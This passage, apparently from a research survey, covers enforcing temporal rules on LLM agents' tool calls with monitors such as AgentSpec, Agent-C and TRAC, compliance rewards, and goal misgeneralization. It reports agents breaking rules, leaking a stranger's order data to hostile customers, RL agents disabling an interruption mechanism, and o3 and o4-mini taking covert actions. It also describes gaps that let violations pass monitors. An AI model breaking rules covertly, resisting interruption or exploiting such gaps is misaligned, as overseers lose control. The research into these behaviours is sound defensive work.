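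A supervisor cannot control some events, such as a machine breaking down. Raman and colleagues use a theorem from control theory to handle them. A supervisor can enforce a rule exactly if and only if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. Developers can check this condition before training. In their example, one robot carries items to a buffer that holds one item, and a second robot takes them away. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. If it picks one up while the buffer is full, and the second robot then breaks down, it may miss the deadline. The closest enforceable rule is stricter and forbids the first robot from picking up an item until the buffer is empty.

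If the server can crash at any time, the closest enforceable rule to Rule 2 is again a ban on lookups. The shop would do better to change the lookup tool so that it writes its own log entry as part of the same call.

Varied training discourages a policy from relying on a cue by making the cue unreliable. If 5% of training runs contain a lookup without the reminder, a policy that depends on the reminder incurs an average penalty of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 per run, which training can reduce. The weight now matters too, since a weight of 30 would raise the average penalty to 1.5. The shop should also include reminders without lookups if it cares about needless entries.

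More varied training runs can teach the agent to break a rule if the reward for breaking it exceeds the penalty. If the developer adds runs in which skipping the log entry earns 5 and leaves the penalty weight at 3, the agent will learn to skip the entry in those runs. But the developer will find out before customers do.

A line in the prompt such as "customer verified, log entry owed" can be enough to show the agent the automaton's state. Quint and colleagues did the equivalent for simulated robots, which reduced the cost accumulated during training in 11 of 12 tasks. But the display is itself a cue, so an agent trained with it and deployed without it is in the same position as the one that lost its reminder. Keeping the display doesn't make the rule more binding, either. An agent that reads "log entry owed" before every call may still skip the entry for a gain of 5.

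## Experiments that enforce rules on tool calls

An agent that reads "log entry owed" can still skip the entry, just as it can break a rule in its prompt. Kamath and colleagues measured how often agents break rules that appear only in the prompt. They ran agents on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a second language model playing the customer, and checked each finished trace against formal versions of the companies' rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed all the rules in 93% of retail runs and 70% of airline runs. GPT-5, another leading model of 2025, did about as well. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, obeyed them all in 23% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs.

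They also wrote 34 tasks in which a hostile customer wants something the rules forbid, such as the details of a stranger's order. Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 4 of the 17 retail tasks among these and carried out the forbidden request in 5.

Stricter wording in the prompt may not make agents follow a rule much more often. Elkoussy and Perez asked agents where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 code repositories, and checked whether they followed the rule that every name in an answer must come from a file the agent had opened. The ordinary prompt already told the agents not to rely on memory, but Qwen3.5-397B never followed the rule. When a second prompt told it to state only what it had read and otherwise say that it didn't know, it followed the rule in 3.7% of runs, mostly by refusing to answer.

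### Trigger, check and response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for rules that a monitor applies while the agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user before sending the money. If a rule has several checks, the monitor responds only when all of them hold. The monitor can end the run, ask a person, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a fixed action such as slowing a car down.

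AgentSpec works inside LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. It can intervene before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. Its checks are ordinary Python functions that receive the user's request and the trace so far. The shop could write Rule 1 with a refund as the trigger and "no earlier verification in the trace" as the check. However, software can't generally test whether a set of rules that use arbitrary functions contradicts itself, though it can do this for LTLf formulas.

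Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs code, and received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as "copy sensitive files". The second controls a robot arm in a household, and received 250 dangerous tasks along with harmless variants. The third drives a car, and was tested in eight scenarios where the car had previously collided, violated traffic rules or got stuck. With AgentSpec, the car passed all eight in every run.

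The code agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of these, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs without the fault that the instruction asked for. Leaving out those programs gives 91%. Most of the remaining misses were programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through their running time. AgentSpec flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in that category.

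Every flagged program needed a person's approval to run, and the researchers played that role themselves. They approved 58 of the 333 flagged programs because they found no harm in them, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work, where few programs are dangerous.

With AgentSpec, the robot completed none of the dangerous tasks, down from as many as 79% without it, depending on the category. AgentSpec also lowered the robot's success rate on harmless tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

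Most of the rules in the code and robot tests concern a single action, so the results provide little evidence about sequence rules. A partial exception is a rule against pouring liquid onto things it could damage, which covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. In one plan, the robot finds a mug, fills it with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours. The last action doesn't name a target, so the monitor has to identify the laptop as the target from an earlier step or from the robot's state.

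Kamath and colleagues later tried AgentSpec on τ-bench, where the sequence of actions matters more. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, AgentSpec raised the share of retail runs that obeyed every rule from 38% to 84%. AgentSpec's checks are Python functions, which can query a database, though Kamath and colleagues say it can't express conditions on the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order. They wrote the AgentSpec rules for this test themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have got a better result.

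### Ordering rules and a logic solver

Kamath and colleagues' own system, Agent-C, uses a more restricted language with a precise meaning in logic. Its main operator is Before, which takes two tools and two conditions. For the shop, a developer could write that before refunding an order, the agent must have called the verification tool for the customer who owns it. After works the same way in the other direction, and Seq requires two calls to occur in a given order. The conditions can refer to arguments, the results of earlier calls, and facts in the database, which Agent-C reads through functions that can't change anything.

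When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into formulas of first-order logic. It then passes them to Z3, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true. Z3 checks whether any complete trace could begin with these calls and satisfy all the rules. If it finds that one could within two minutes, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call. A timeout can therefore block a call that breaks no rule, but it can't let a violation through.

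Kamath and colleagues' definition of compliance would forbid every lookup under Rule 2, but the test that Agent-C runs allows the lookup in v l because a log entry could still follow. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and checks it with Z3 again. If a log entry is still missing, the run ends with an error status. The proof that Agent-C's runs comply with the rules covers only runs that end without this status, so it does not guarantee compliance with Rule 2 here either.

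Because Z3 checks all the rules together, Agent-C also detects conflicts between rules before any of them is broken, as a global monitor does.

Kamath and colleagues report that the share of runs that obeyed every rule, which they call conformance, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting values match the averages over all 199 tasks, including the 34 with a hostile customer, while the table shows only the ordinary tasks. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row of the table.

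| Agent and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Success rose in every row, but a run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and obeys the rules. Some of the gain may therefore come from agents that would have completed the task without enforcement but broken a rule. Finding out whether enforcement also prevented agents from completing some tasks would require counting all completed tasks, including those where the agent broke a rule.

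### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C uses the same formulas to block calls and to judge the finished trace, so a correctly working program should score 100%. Harm on the hostile tasks fell to 0%, but this follows from the definitions too, because a run counts as harmful only if it also breaks a rule.

The figure doesn't show that the formulas express what the company wants. The retail company's written rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts the original payment method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Unless something else checks who owns the card, an agent could put the refund on a stranger's gift card and still satisfy the formula.

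Confirmation has a similar gap. Customers must explicitly approve some changes, and they do so in the chat, but Agent-C's trace contains only tool calls. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval in the trace. A formula can require the agent to call this tool before a change, but it can't establish that the customer said yes. Unconfirmed changes were common among the calls that LEANGUARD stopped, so this gap could matter in practice.

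The guarantee still has value despite these examples. If somebody discovers the gift-card problem, correcting the formula once fixes it for every later run, whereas a corrected prompt would still rely on the model to follow it.

### Warning the agent or ending the run

Developers also have to choose what happens after a monitor rejects a call. Elkoussy and Perez tested two options and compared each with no intervention. Under block-and-warn, the monitor rejects the call and warns the agent, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it. Under soft-block, the agent also gets an error message, but the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

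The experiment ran each of seven models 360 times in each setting. The prompts describe 12 kinds of workflow at five levels of difficulty, with loops and branches that the agent has to follow. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. The table gives the average compliance score and the share of correct final answers.

| Model | Score: no intervention | Score: block-and-warn | Score: soft-block | Correct: no intervention | Correct: block-and-warn | Correct: soft-block |
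|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
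| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised the compliance score of five models and slightly lowered it for the two Qwen models. Soft-block gave the lowest score for three models (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6) and the highest for Qwen3.5-397B. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was worst for four models, but their results show three.

Stopping an agent after repeated breaches can lower its compliance, because many rules require calls and a stopped agent can't make them. Suppose that without enforcement, the shop's agent produces v l e e e e e g. It sends three emails too many and then writes the log entry, so it breaks only Rule 3 and scores 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. Under soft-block, the monitor rejects the third, fourth and fifth emails and ends the run. The trace is now v l e e. It satisfies Rule 3, but the log entry is missing, so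 the score falls to 1 − 3/14, or 0.79.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fit this explanation. Soft-block raised the model's pass rate on checks of the overall order of calls from 12% to 35%. But the model's pass rate fell from 65% to 21% on checks that it took the right branch, which it can't pass without reaching the branch.

Ending the run could also do damage in the shop. If the agent pays a refund and the monitor then stops it, nobody records the payment. Elkoussy and Perez warn about this kind of half-finished transaction, although their arithmetic tools can't produce one.

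The lower score also counts against the agent, even though the monitor ended the run. ContrAgent uses assumptions about the environment, and the shop could do the same by writing down the assumption that the agent can continue until it chooses to stop. Then, if the monitor or a server crash ended the run early, the missing log entry would not count as the agent's failure. The shop would still have to report the missing entry somewhere else.

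All seven models made fewer ordering mistakes under block-and-warn, but six made more mistakes in the exact arguments of their calls, and five gave fewer correct answers. The average share of correct answers rose by about 2 percentage points, but only because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94% correct to 71%. Soft-block lowered the share of correct answers for every model.

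Whether this counts as an improvement depends partly on the weights. An ordering rule has a weight of 3 or 4 and a rule about exact arguments has a weight of 1, so a model's compliance can rise while it gets more arguments and answers wrong.

False alarms may be one cause of the lost accuracy. Nearly all of the roughly 135,000 interventions under block-and-warn came from two layers of rules, L2 and L3. As AgentLTL defines them, these rules have no bad prefix, because the agent could still make the required calls later. A monitor that blocked only definite violations would therefore never have intervened for these rules. The checks during the run seem stricter than the rules behind the score, perhaps because they compare each call with the next one expected.

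The agents could override a warning by repeating the blocked call, but they did so after only about 1% of warnings about the sequence and 4% of warnings about arguments. When the monitor blocked a call by mistake, the call therefore usually stayed blocked. Gemma-4-26B, a weak model, received over three quarters of the warnings for L2 and L3, so these percentages mostly describe its behavior.

### Predicting a breach

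A monitor that waits for a forbidden call can intervene only at the last moment, and for Rule 2 it cannot intervene before the run ends. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adds a forecast. In its system, TRAC, a labelling program first decides which basic statements, such as "the agent issued a refund", are true at each step. TRAC then updates each temporal formula to describe what the rest of the run must still satisfy.

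For Rule 2, the formula starts as G(l → F g). After a lookup, it becomes F g ∧ G(l → F g), meaning that a log entry is still required and the rule continues to apply. A log entry turns it back into G(l → F g). For Rule 1, a refund before verification turns the formula into "false", and a verification turns it into "true". This method gives the same verdicts as an automaton, but the remaining formula is readable, and a developer can add a rule during a run without building a new automaton.

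To make a forecast, TRAC has the model write several possible continuations of the run. The estimated probability of a breach within k steps is

(number of continuations that contain a breach) / (number of continuations).

If the estimate reaches a threshold, TRAC can discard the proposed action and sample another, add a reminder of the rule at risk of being broken to the prompt, or let a safer model choose the next action. Suppose the shop's agent has opened an order without verifying the customer, and in nine of ten sampled continuations it pays the refund next. The estimate is 0.9, so TRAC could remind the agent about verification before it proposes the refund.

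Rare breaches are harder to forecast. If the true probability of a breach is 5%, all ten samples will contain no breach about 60% of the time. In Alamdari and colleagues' formula for longer forecasts, the model also writes the later steps without any new input, so for an agent with tools it has to generate the tools' results itself. A forecast for the shop could be wrong because the model predicts that every customer passes the identity check.

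Forecasting doesn't help with Rule 2 as it stands, because TRAC uses a version of temporal logic for runs that never end. In such a run, a log entry can always come later, so no continuation ever contains a breach of Rule 2. The shop would have to label the end of the run as an event and require the log entry before it:

G(l → (¬end U g)).

A continuation in which the agent opens an order and finishes without logging it would then count as a breach.

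Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three simulated settings where an agent delivers packages, cooks a meal or does simple science experiments. They report that intervening based on forecasts considerably reduced the number of broken rules and mostly preserved task performance. The method can't guarantee that an agent will break no rules, because it acts on an estimate.

They also compared TRAC with language models that judge a whole log on their own. Even with labels from a small model, TRAC detected violations at least as well as leading models acting as judges. The judges became less accurate as the events in a rule moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. The comparison slightly favours TRAC, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself with perfect labels. This bias shouldn't matter much for tool calls, whose names the log records exactly, but it matters more for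 statements such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly".

Kamath and colleagues' results also count against using language models as judges. DynaGuard, the guardrail that failed to stop the disclosure of Sofia Li's order, reduced Qwen3-32B's success on ordinary retail tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%, yet the agent still broke a rule in 23% of the runs. For some purposes, such a judge is worse than no monitor, though DynaGuard left success on the airline tasks nearly unchanged.

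### Rules from a model or from past runs

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so several researchers had language models write them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 about a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some failed because they listed the specific files in the examples instead of covering sensitive files in general.

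Wang and colleagues report that o1's rules for the robot stopped 95.56% of dangerous tasks, but they also give 95.56% as the rules' precision, the share of flagged tasks that were dangerous. The figure is probably the precision, since they also report that the rules caught only 70.96% of dangerous tasks. One rule meant to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Another missed the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. For the car, o1's rules worked in five of the eight scenarios, partly by braking suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

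Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with Agent-C's language. It translated the written retail rules into formal ones, which Kamath and colleagues tested with Qwen3-8B as the agent. Conformance was 100% and task success was 42.1%, the same as with formal rules written by people. Claude tended to add unnecessary checks. As before, 100% conformance doesn't show that a formula has the right meaning, so somebody still has to read it.

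A shop with many good past runs could try to learn an automaton from them instead. Suppose its archive contains only v l r g and v l g. An automaton that accepts just these two traces would reject v l g r, which breaks none of the three rules. An automaton with a single accepting state would accept all three traces, but also trace B. Both automata accept every run in the archive, so good runs alone can't show which is better.

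Methods for learning automata usually start with one state for each beginning of a trace, then merge states that seem to lead to similar endings. Each merge lets the automaton accept more sequences, which reduces false alarms but may let a breach through. The shop can estimate the rate of false alarms by testing the automaton on good runs held out of the learning, but it needs some bad runs to estimate the rate of missed breaches.

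A learned automaton can also turn habits into rules. If the agent happened to send an email after every refund in the archive, the automaton might report a run without that email. Such a report might be a useful reason for a person to review the run, but it would be a poor reason to block a call.

### False alarms, cost and weights

A monitor's own checks can account for only a small part of the time it adds to a run. AgentSpec takes under 3 milliseconds for its checks, in runs that last 10 to 25 seconds on average. But when Kamath and colleagues used it on τ-bench with Qwen3-32B, the average run took 409 seconds, compared with 333 without a monitor. Most of the difference probably came from the language model, which has to generate another response after each rejected call. Runs with Agent-C took 480 seconds, 44% longer than runs without a monitor. Runs with DynaGuard took 494 seconds and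 needed about a fifth more graphics memory.

Agent-C wastes fewer tokens if it can go back to the start of a rejected call and continue from there, rather than discard the whole output and prompt again. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, going back discarded an average of 18 tokens each time the agent ran the model, compared with 257 for prompting again. The success rate was also higher, at 42.1% compared with 36.5%. With closed models, Agent-C has to discard the whole output and prompt again.

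Under block-and-warn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 6 more calls per run and Gemma-4-26B about 10 more. Forecasts could add even more overhead, since ten continuations of three steps each would require 30 extra model outputs before every action.

| System | False alarms | Cost | Effect on task success | Use of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 58 of 333 flagged programs were harmless | Milliseconds per check, plus the time of anyone it asks | Robot's harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | None; each rule has its own response |
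| Agent-C | Possible when the solver runs out of time | 44% more time with Qwen3-32B | Rose by 1.5 to 4.8 points for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | None; every rule is hard |
| AgentLTL, block-and-warn | Likely, if checks during the run are stricter than the scored rules | Up to about 10 extra calls per run | Fewer correct answers for five of seven models | In the score only |
| AgentLTL, soft-block | As above | Runs usually no longer than without a monitor | Fewer correct answers for all seven models | In the score only |
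| TRAC with forecasts | Depend on the threshold | Several extra model outputs per step | Mostly unchanged | None; one threshold for the probability of a breach |

No monitor in these experiments used weights to decide whether to allow a call. AgentLTL comes closest, but its weights affect only the score. During a run, a separate severity level for each rule determines whether the monitor logs a breach, warns the agent or ends the run. The system does not link weight to severity, so a developer could give a rule a high weight and a mild severity, or the reverse.

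AgentSpec comes closest to DECLARE's treatment of optional rules, since it can request a person's approval and then proceed. This works for a bank transfer, but the shop would need a lot of staff to approve a third of its emails.

To use weights, TRAC would only need to multiply each forecast probability by the rule's weight and apply its threshold to the result, the expected penalty. Suppose it forecasts a 30% chance of a refund before verification, which has a weight of 10, and a 90% chance of one surplus email, which has a weight of 1. With a threshold of 50% on the probability, TRAC would intervene to prevent the email but not the refund. The expected penalties are 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the refund and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the email, so with a threshold of 2, TRAC would remind the agent to verify the customer and not act on the email.

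## Experiments that train agents on rules

In AgentLTL's tests, blocking tool calls reduced ordering mistakes, but most models gave fewer correct answers. Elkoussy and Perez also tried training a model on the compliance score so that it would follow a procedure without a monitor running.

### The compliance score as a reward

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, on 300 tasks built from 15 workflow patterns. Each task needed three to eight calls to four arithmetic tools. The model attempted every task 16 times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. They added an unrelated call to the beginning or end of many tasks to discourage the model from memorizing fixed sequences. The run took about 317 hours on a single Nvidia machine.

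The reward for an attempt was

R = 0.5 × C + 0.25 × A + 0.25 × exp(−d),

where C is the compliance score. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. The distance d compares the attempt with a reference trace. A missing call, an extra call or a wrong tool adds 1, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

Suppose the shop used this reward with v l r g as the reference trace, and every run ended with a correct reply. The trace l v r g breaks no rule but is two edits from the reference, so its reward is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.78. The trace v l r breaks Rule 2 but is only one edit away, so its reward is 0.5 × 11/14 + 0.25 + 0.25 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.73. The agent therefore loses almost as much reward for opening the order before verifying the customer, which no rule forbids, as for skipping the log entry. In Elkoussy and Perez's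 tasks, the prompt prescribes the whole procedure, so departing from the reference is usually a mistake. A shop whose rules leave the agent some freedom should probably give the distance a smaller weight.

### Results on new tasks

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers (83) | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
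| Trained patterns with extra calls (100) | 0.619 | 0.769 | 12.0% | 46.0% |
| Unseen patterns (39) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Renamed tools (39) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Benchmark: longer versions of trained patterns | 0.616 | 0.878 | 30.0% | 73.3% |
| Benchmark: new combinations of familiar parts | 0.525 | 0.724 | 4.2% | 49.5% |
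| Benchmark: no counterpart in training | 0.606 | 0.724 | 13.3% | 46.7% |

Compliance and accuracy rose in every row. The renamed tools had names from fields such as finance and healthcare, and their arguments had new names too, so the model can't simply have learned to call `tool_b` after `tool_a`. On both the unseen patterns and the renamed tools, it answered 15 more of the 39 tasks correctly than before.

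The gains were smaller, however, on tasks that differed from the training tasks. Compliance rose by 0.286 on trained patterns with new numbers, 0.175 on unseen patterns and 0.125 with renamed tools. It's hard to tell how much the new names reduced the gain, because the gain was also small (0.150) on trained patterns with an extra call, even though the model had practised such calls.

The last row of the table comes from a single workflow, probably about 30 of the 360 tasks, in which the model explores a network of connected nodes using two tools that never appeared in training. Elkoussy and Perez call the gain in this row their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill. The gain is encouraging, but one workflow is weak evidence for that conclusion.

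Some of the improvement on the full benchmark came from the model no longer repeating tools without progress. It had often done this before training, and broken ordering rules in the process. Its average number of calls per task fell from 50.5 before training to 9.1 after. Reference traces at the hardest levels can have up to 50 calls, so the trained model may also have stopped too early on some long tasks. The unseen patterns give a cleaner comparison because compliance rose there even though the number of calls hardly changed (6.3 before and 5.8 after).

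### Patterns that training didn't fix

One benchmark workflow, which combines nested loops with branches, stayed at 0% correct. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the reward can't guide a model that doesn't produce even part of the required trace.

Compliance also fell on three of the 17 patterns in the smaller tests, all of which the model had trained on. The largest drop was on a simple nested loop, where compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560 and correct answers fell from six to one out of seven. Elkoussy and Perez say the untrained model had passed with very short traces that satisfied lenient rules, while the trained model attempted the whole loop and failed. But this doesn't explain the untrained model's six correct answers, which depend on the tools' results. With only seven tasks, some of the drop could also be due to chance.

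The experiment used one small model and tools that always work and return the same result for the same input. The published results cover only one mix of the three reward terms, so they don't separate the effect of the compliance score from that of imitating the reference trace. A comparison run without the compliance score would help separate them.

Every prompt also described the procedure, so the model may have become better at following written instructions in order rather than learning a rule it would follow without being reminded. The shop's agent needs to verify customers even if the conversation never mentions it. Breaking the procedure gained the model nothing in these tasks, so they don't test whether it would accept a penalty for a large enough gain.

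### Obeying a rule without exercising it

An agent can have a perfect record on Rule 2 simply because it never looks up an order. To detect this, Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proposes taking a run that satisfies the rules and checking whether it would still have satisfied them if the required action had been impossible.

The required action in Rule 2 is the log entry. If log entries were impossible, G(l → F g) could hold only in runs with no lookup, so the rule would become G ¬l. Trace A contains a lookup, so it fails this stricter rule, which means its log entry was needed. A run in which the agent only verifies the customer and sends an email passes the stricter rule, so Rule 2 had no effect on that run. Bacchiani defines the vacuity of part of a rule as the share of a given policy's successful runs in which that part was not needed.

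One experiment uses FrozenLake, a standard grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added a square that, once entered, obliges the agent to visit a second square later. One eight-move route crosses both squares, and another eight-move route avoids them. Both routes reach the goal and obey the rule, so they score the same on the usual measures.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a reward at the end of the run for satisfying the whole specification, and that final reward plus signals for progress along the way. Agents trained with only the final reward avoided the obligation more often than equally successful policies did. Their vacuity, a measure of this avoidance from 0 to 1, was 0.237 higher on average. Compared with equally successful policies, vacuity was 0.165 lower for agents that also received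 progress signals and not clearly different for agents trained with the task reward.

Similarly, an agent that the shop rewards for obeying Rule 2 might learn to answer customers without opening their orders. It would have a perfect logging record, but no one would know what it does when a question requires opening an order. The shop should test it on tasks that require this before deploying it.

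Bacchiani sorts the possible explanations for a policy's record into six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies exercise part of the rule to different degrees, and the training reward makes a difference | The two FrozenLake routes |
| Invariance | The environment gives that part the same role under every reward | A taxi must revisit a place after a maintenance warning, but every policy avoids the warning |
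| Attenuation | Policies differ, but the training reward doesn't explain why | An office robot may collect coffee or mail first, and about half the policies choose each order |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The task reward favours breaking the rule | With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 agents disabled the mechanism for interrupting them |
| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards fail to produce an obedient policy, or do so unreliably | In a 9 × 9 grid, two rewards succeeded in 0 of 28 runs and progress signals in all 28 |
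| Specification-ablation hazard | The experiment meant to show the rule's influence on training isn't valid | Weakening a rule and training again |

A single reward at the end can be hard to learn from. On the 9 × 9 grid, even two million practice runs didn't produce a rule-following policy, although one existed.

Training a second agent without Rule 2 and comparing it with the first may not show the shop whether Rule 2 influenced training. An agent that obeys all three rules also obeys Rules 1 and 3, so it earns the maximum reward for compliance in both cases. The second agent may keep logging because nothing discourages it. Any difference between the two agents may depend on which of several equally good policies each training run happened to reach. Bacchiani proves that this problem arises whenever some policy can satisfy the stronger rule with certainty.

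To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani audited 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. These contain 4,526 parts that a researcher could try to weaken. For 3,482 of them, an experiment couldn't distinguish weakening that part from weakening another. Only 631 parts, about 14%, passed the initial screening, and none of those in the DeepLTL formulas passed every check. The audit concerns how researchers can test the rules. It doesn't measure how policies behave, because Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications.

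A better experiment compares two incompatible rules. In FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the square that creates the obligation and another 50 to avoid it. Both groups could earn the same task reward. Every agent learned the rule it was trained on, and the two groups' movements differed by far more than chance would explain. Training on a rule can therefore change behaviour, even though deleting the rule may not reveal that effect.

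The environments are small enough for Bacchiani to calculate the best policies exactly, which isn't possible for a language model. The matched excess appeared in only one environment, though it persisted there with different reward sizes and a second learning algorithm. The vacuity check is easier to transfer, since a program can apply it to any recorded trace.

### Imposing rules on robots trained in different ways

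An agent's training can also affect how well it copes with rules added later. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) imposed rules on three existing models that control a simulated household robot and had not been trained on those rules. SPOC was trained to imitate the shortest routes to objects, PoliFormer was trained with reinforcement learning, and FLaRe is SPOC with further training by reinforcement learning.

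The robot had to find a laptop. It also had to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of all forbidden areas:

F[0,180] R₁ ∧ F[0,180] R₂ ∧ F[0,180] R₃ ∧ G[0,180] ¬forbidden.

The brackets give each operator's time window, as in signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measured quantities and time limits.

The enforcement uses a helper policy meant to satisfy the rule without regard to the laptop. For each action the robot could take next, a program simulates that action followed by the helper's actions. The program keeps the action available if the rule would still hold at the end, and masks it otherwise. This guarantees compliance if the simulation matches the robot's real movements and the helper can satisfy the rule from the start.

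All three models broke the rule in all 200 runs without enforcement and in none with it. They differed in how often they still found the laptop.

| | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Imitation | Reinforcement | Imitation, then reinforcement |
| Found the laptop without the rule | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| With the rule, helper 1 | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| With the rule, helper 2 | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

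An imposed rule makes the robot go to places it wouldn't otherwise go. A model that has only imitated direct routes has little practice continuing from such places, while a model trained by trial and error has probably recovered from many detours. The comparison between SPOC and FLaRe supports this explanation best, because FLaRe is a further-trained version of SPOC. However, the comparison covers only one task in one house, and FLaRe had more training overall.

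Both helpers satisfied the rule every time, but the second lowered every model's success more than the first did, perhaps because it left fewer actions available. A shop that puts a monitor around its agent might also see the agent succeed less often, because an agent trained only on transcripts of smooth conversations may not know what to do after the monitor rejects a refund.

### Goal misgeneralization since 2021

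The term goal misgeneralization comes from experiments with game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on games with randomly generated levels. In one game, the agent had to reach a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Moving the coin in some training levels reduced the problem.

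*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the reward was closer to a sequence rule. An agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order, and it trained alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When it was given a new partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too, and kept doing so despite receiving penalties.

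*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary incompetence, where an agent simply performs badly in a new situation. The remedies differ. If the shop's agent skips log entries because it can't work out how to use a new logging tool, better general abilities should help. If it has learned to log only after a reminder, better abilities could just speed up its other work without improving its logging.

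Later work has looked for training methods that prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that agents trained on randomized grid worlds can still learn the wrong goal.

The paper proposes minimizing the largest regret instead of maximizing the average reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the shop's lookup tool omits its reminder in one training run out of a thousand, and an agent that relies on the reminder then incurs the penalty of 3. Its average loss is only 0.003 per run, so training on average reward may never correct the behavior. But its regret in that run is 3, however rare such runs are, so a method that looks for the largest regret would keep returning to that case.

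The paper proves that an approximate solution to the regret problem rules out goal misgeneralization, as it defines the term, while an approximate solution to the average-reward problem doesn't. In the experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. They also need training situations in which the reminder is missing, because without them the agent's regret is zero throughout training.

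### Training on written principles

Leading developers also train models on rules in ordinary language. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied this approach in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

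In 26 evaluations that included more than 180 environments and differed greatly from the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The principles carried over well to these settings, which differed from training much more than a renamed tool would.

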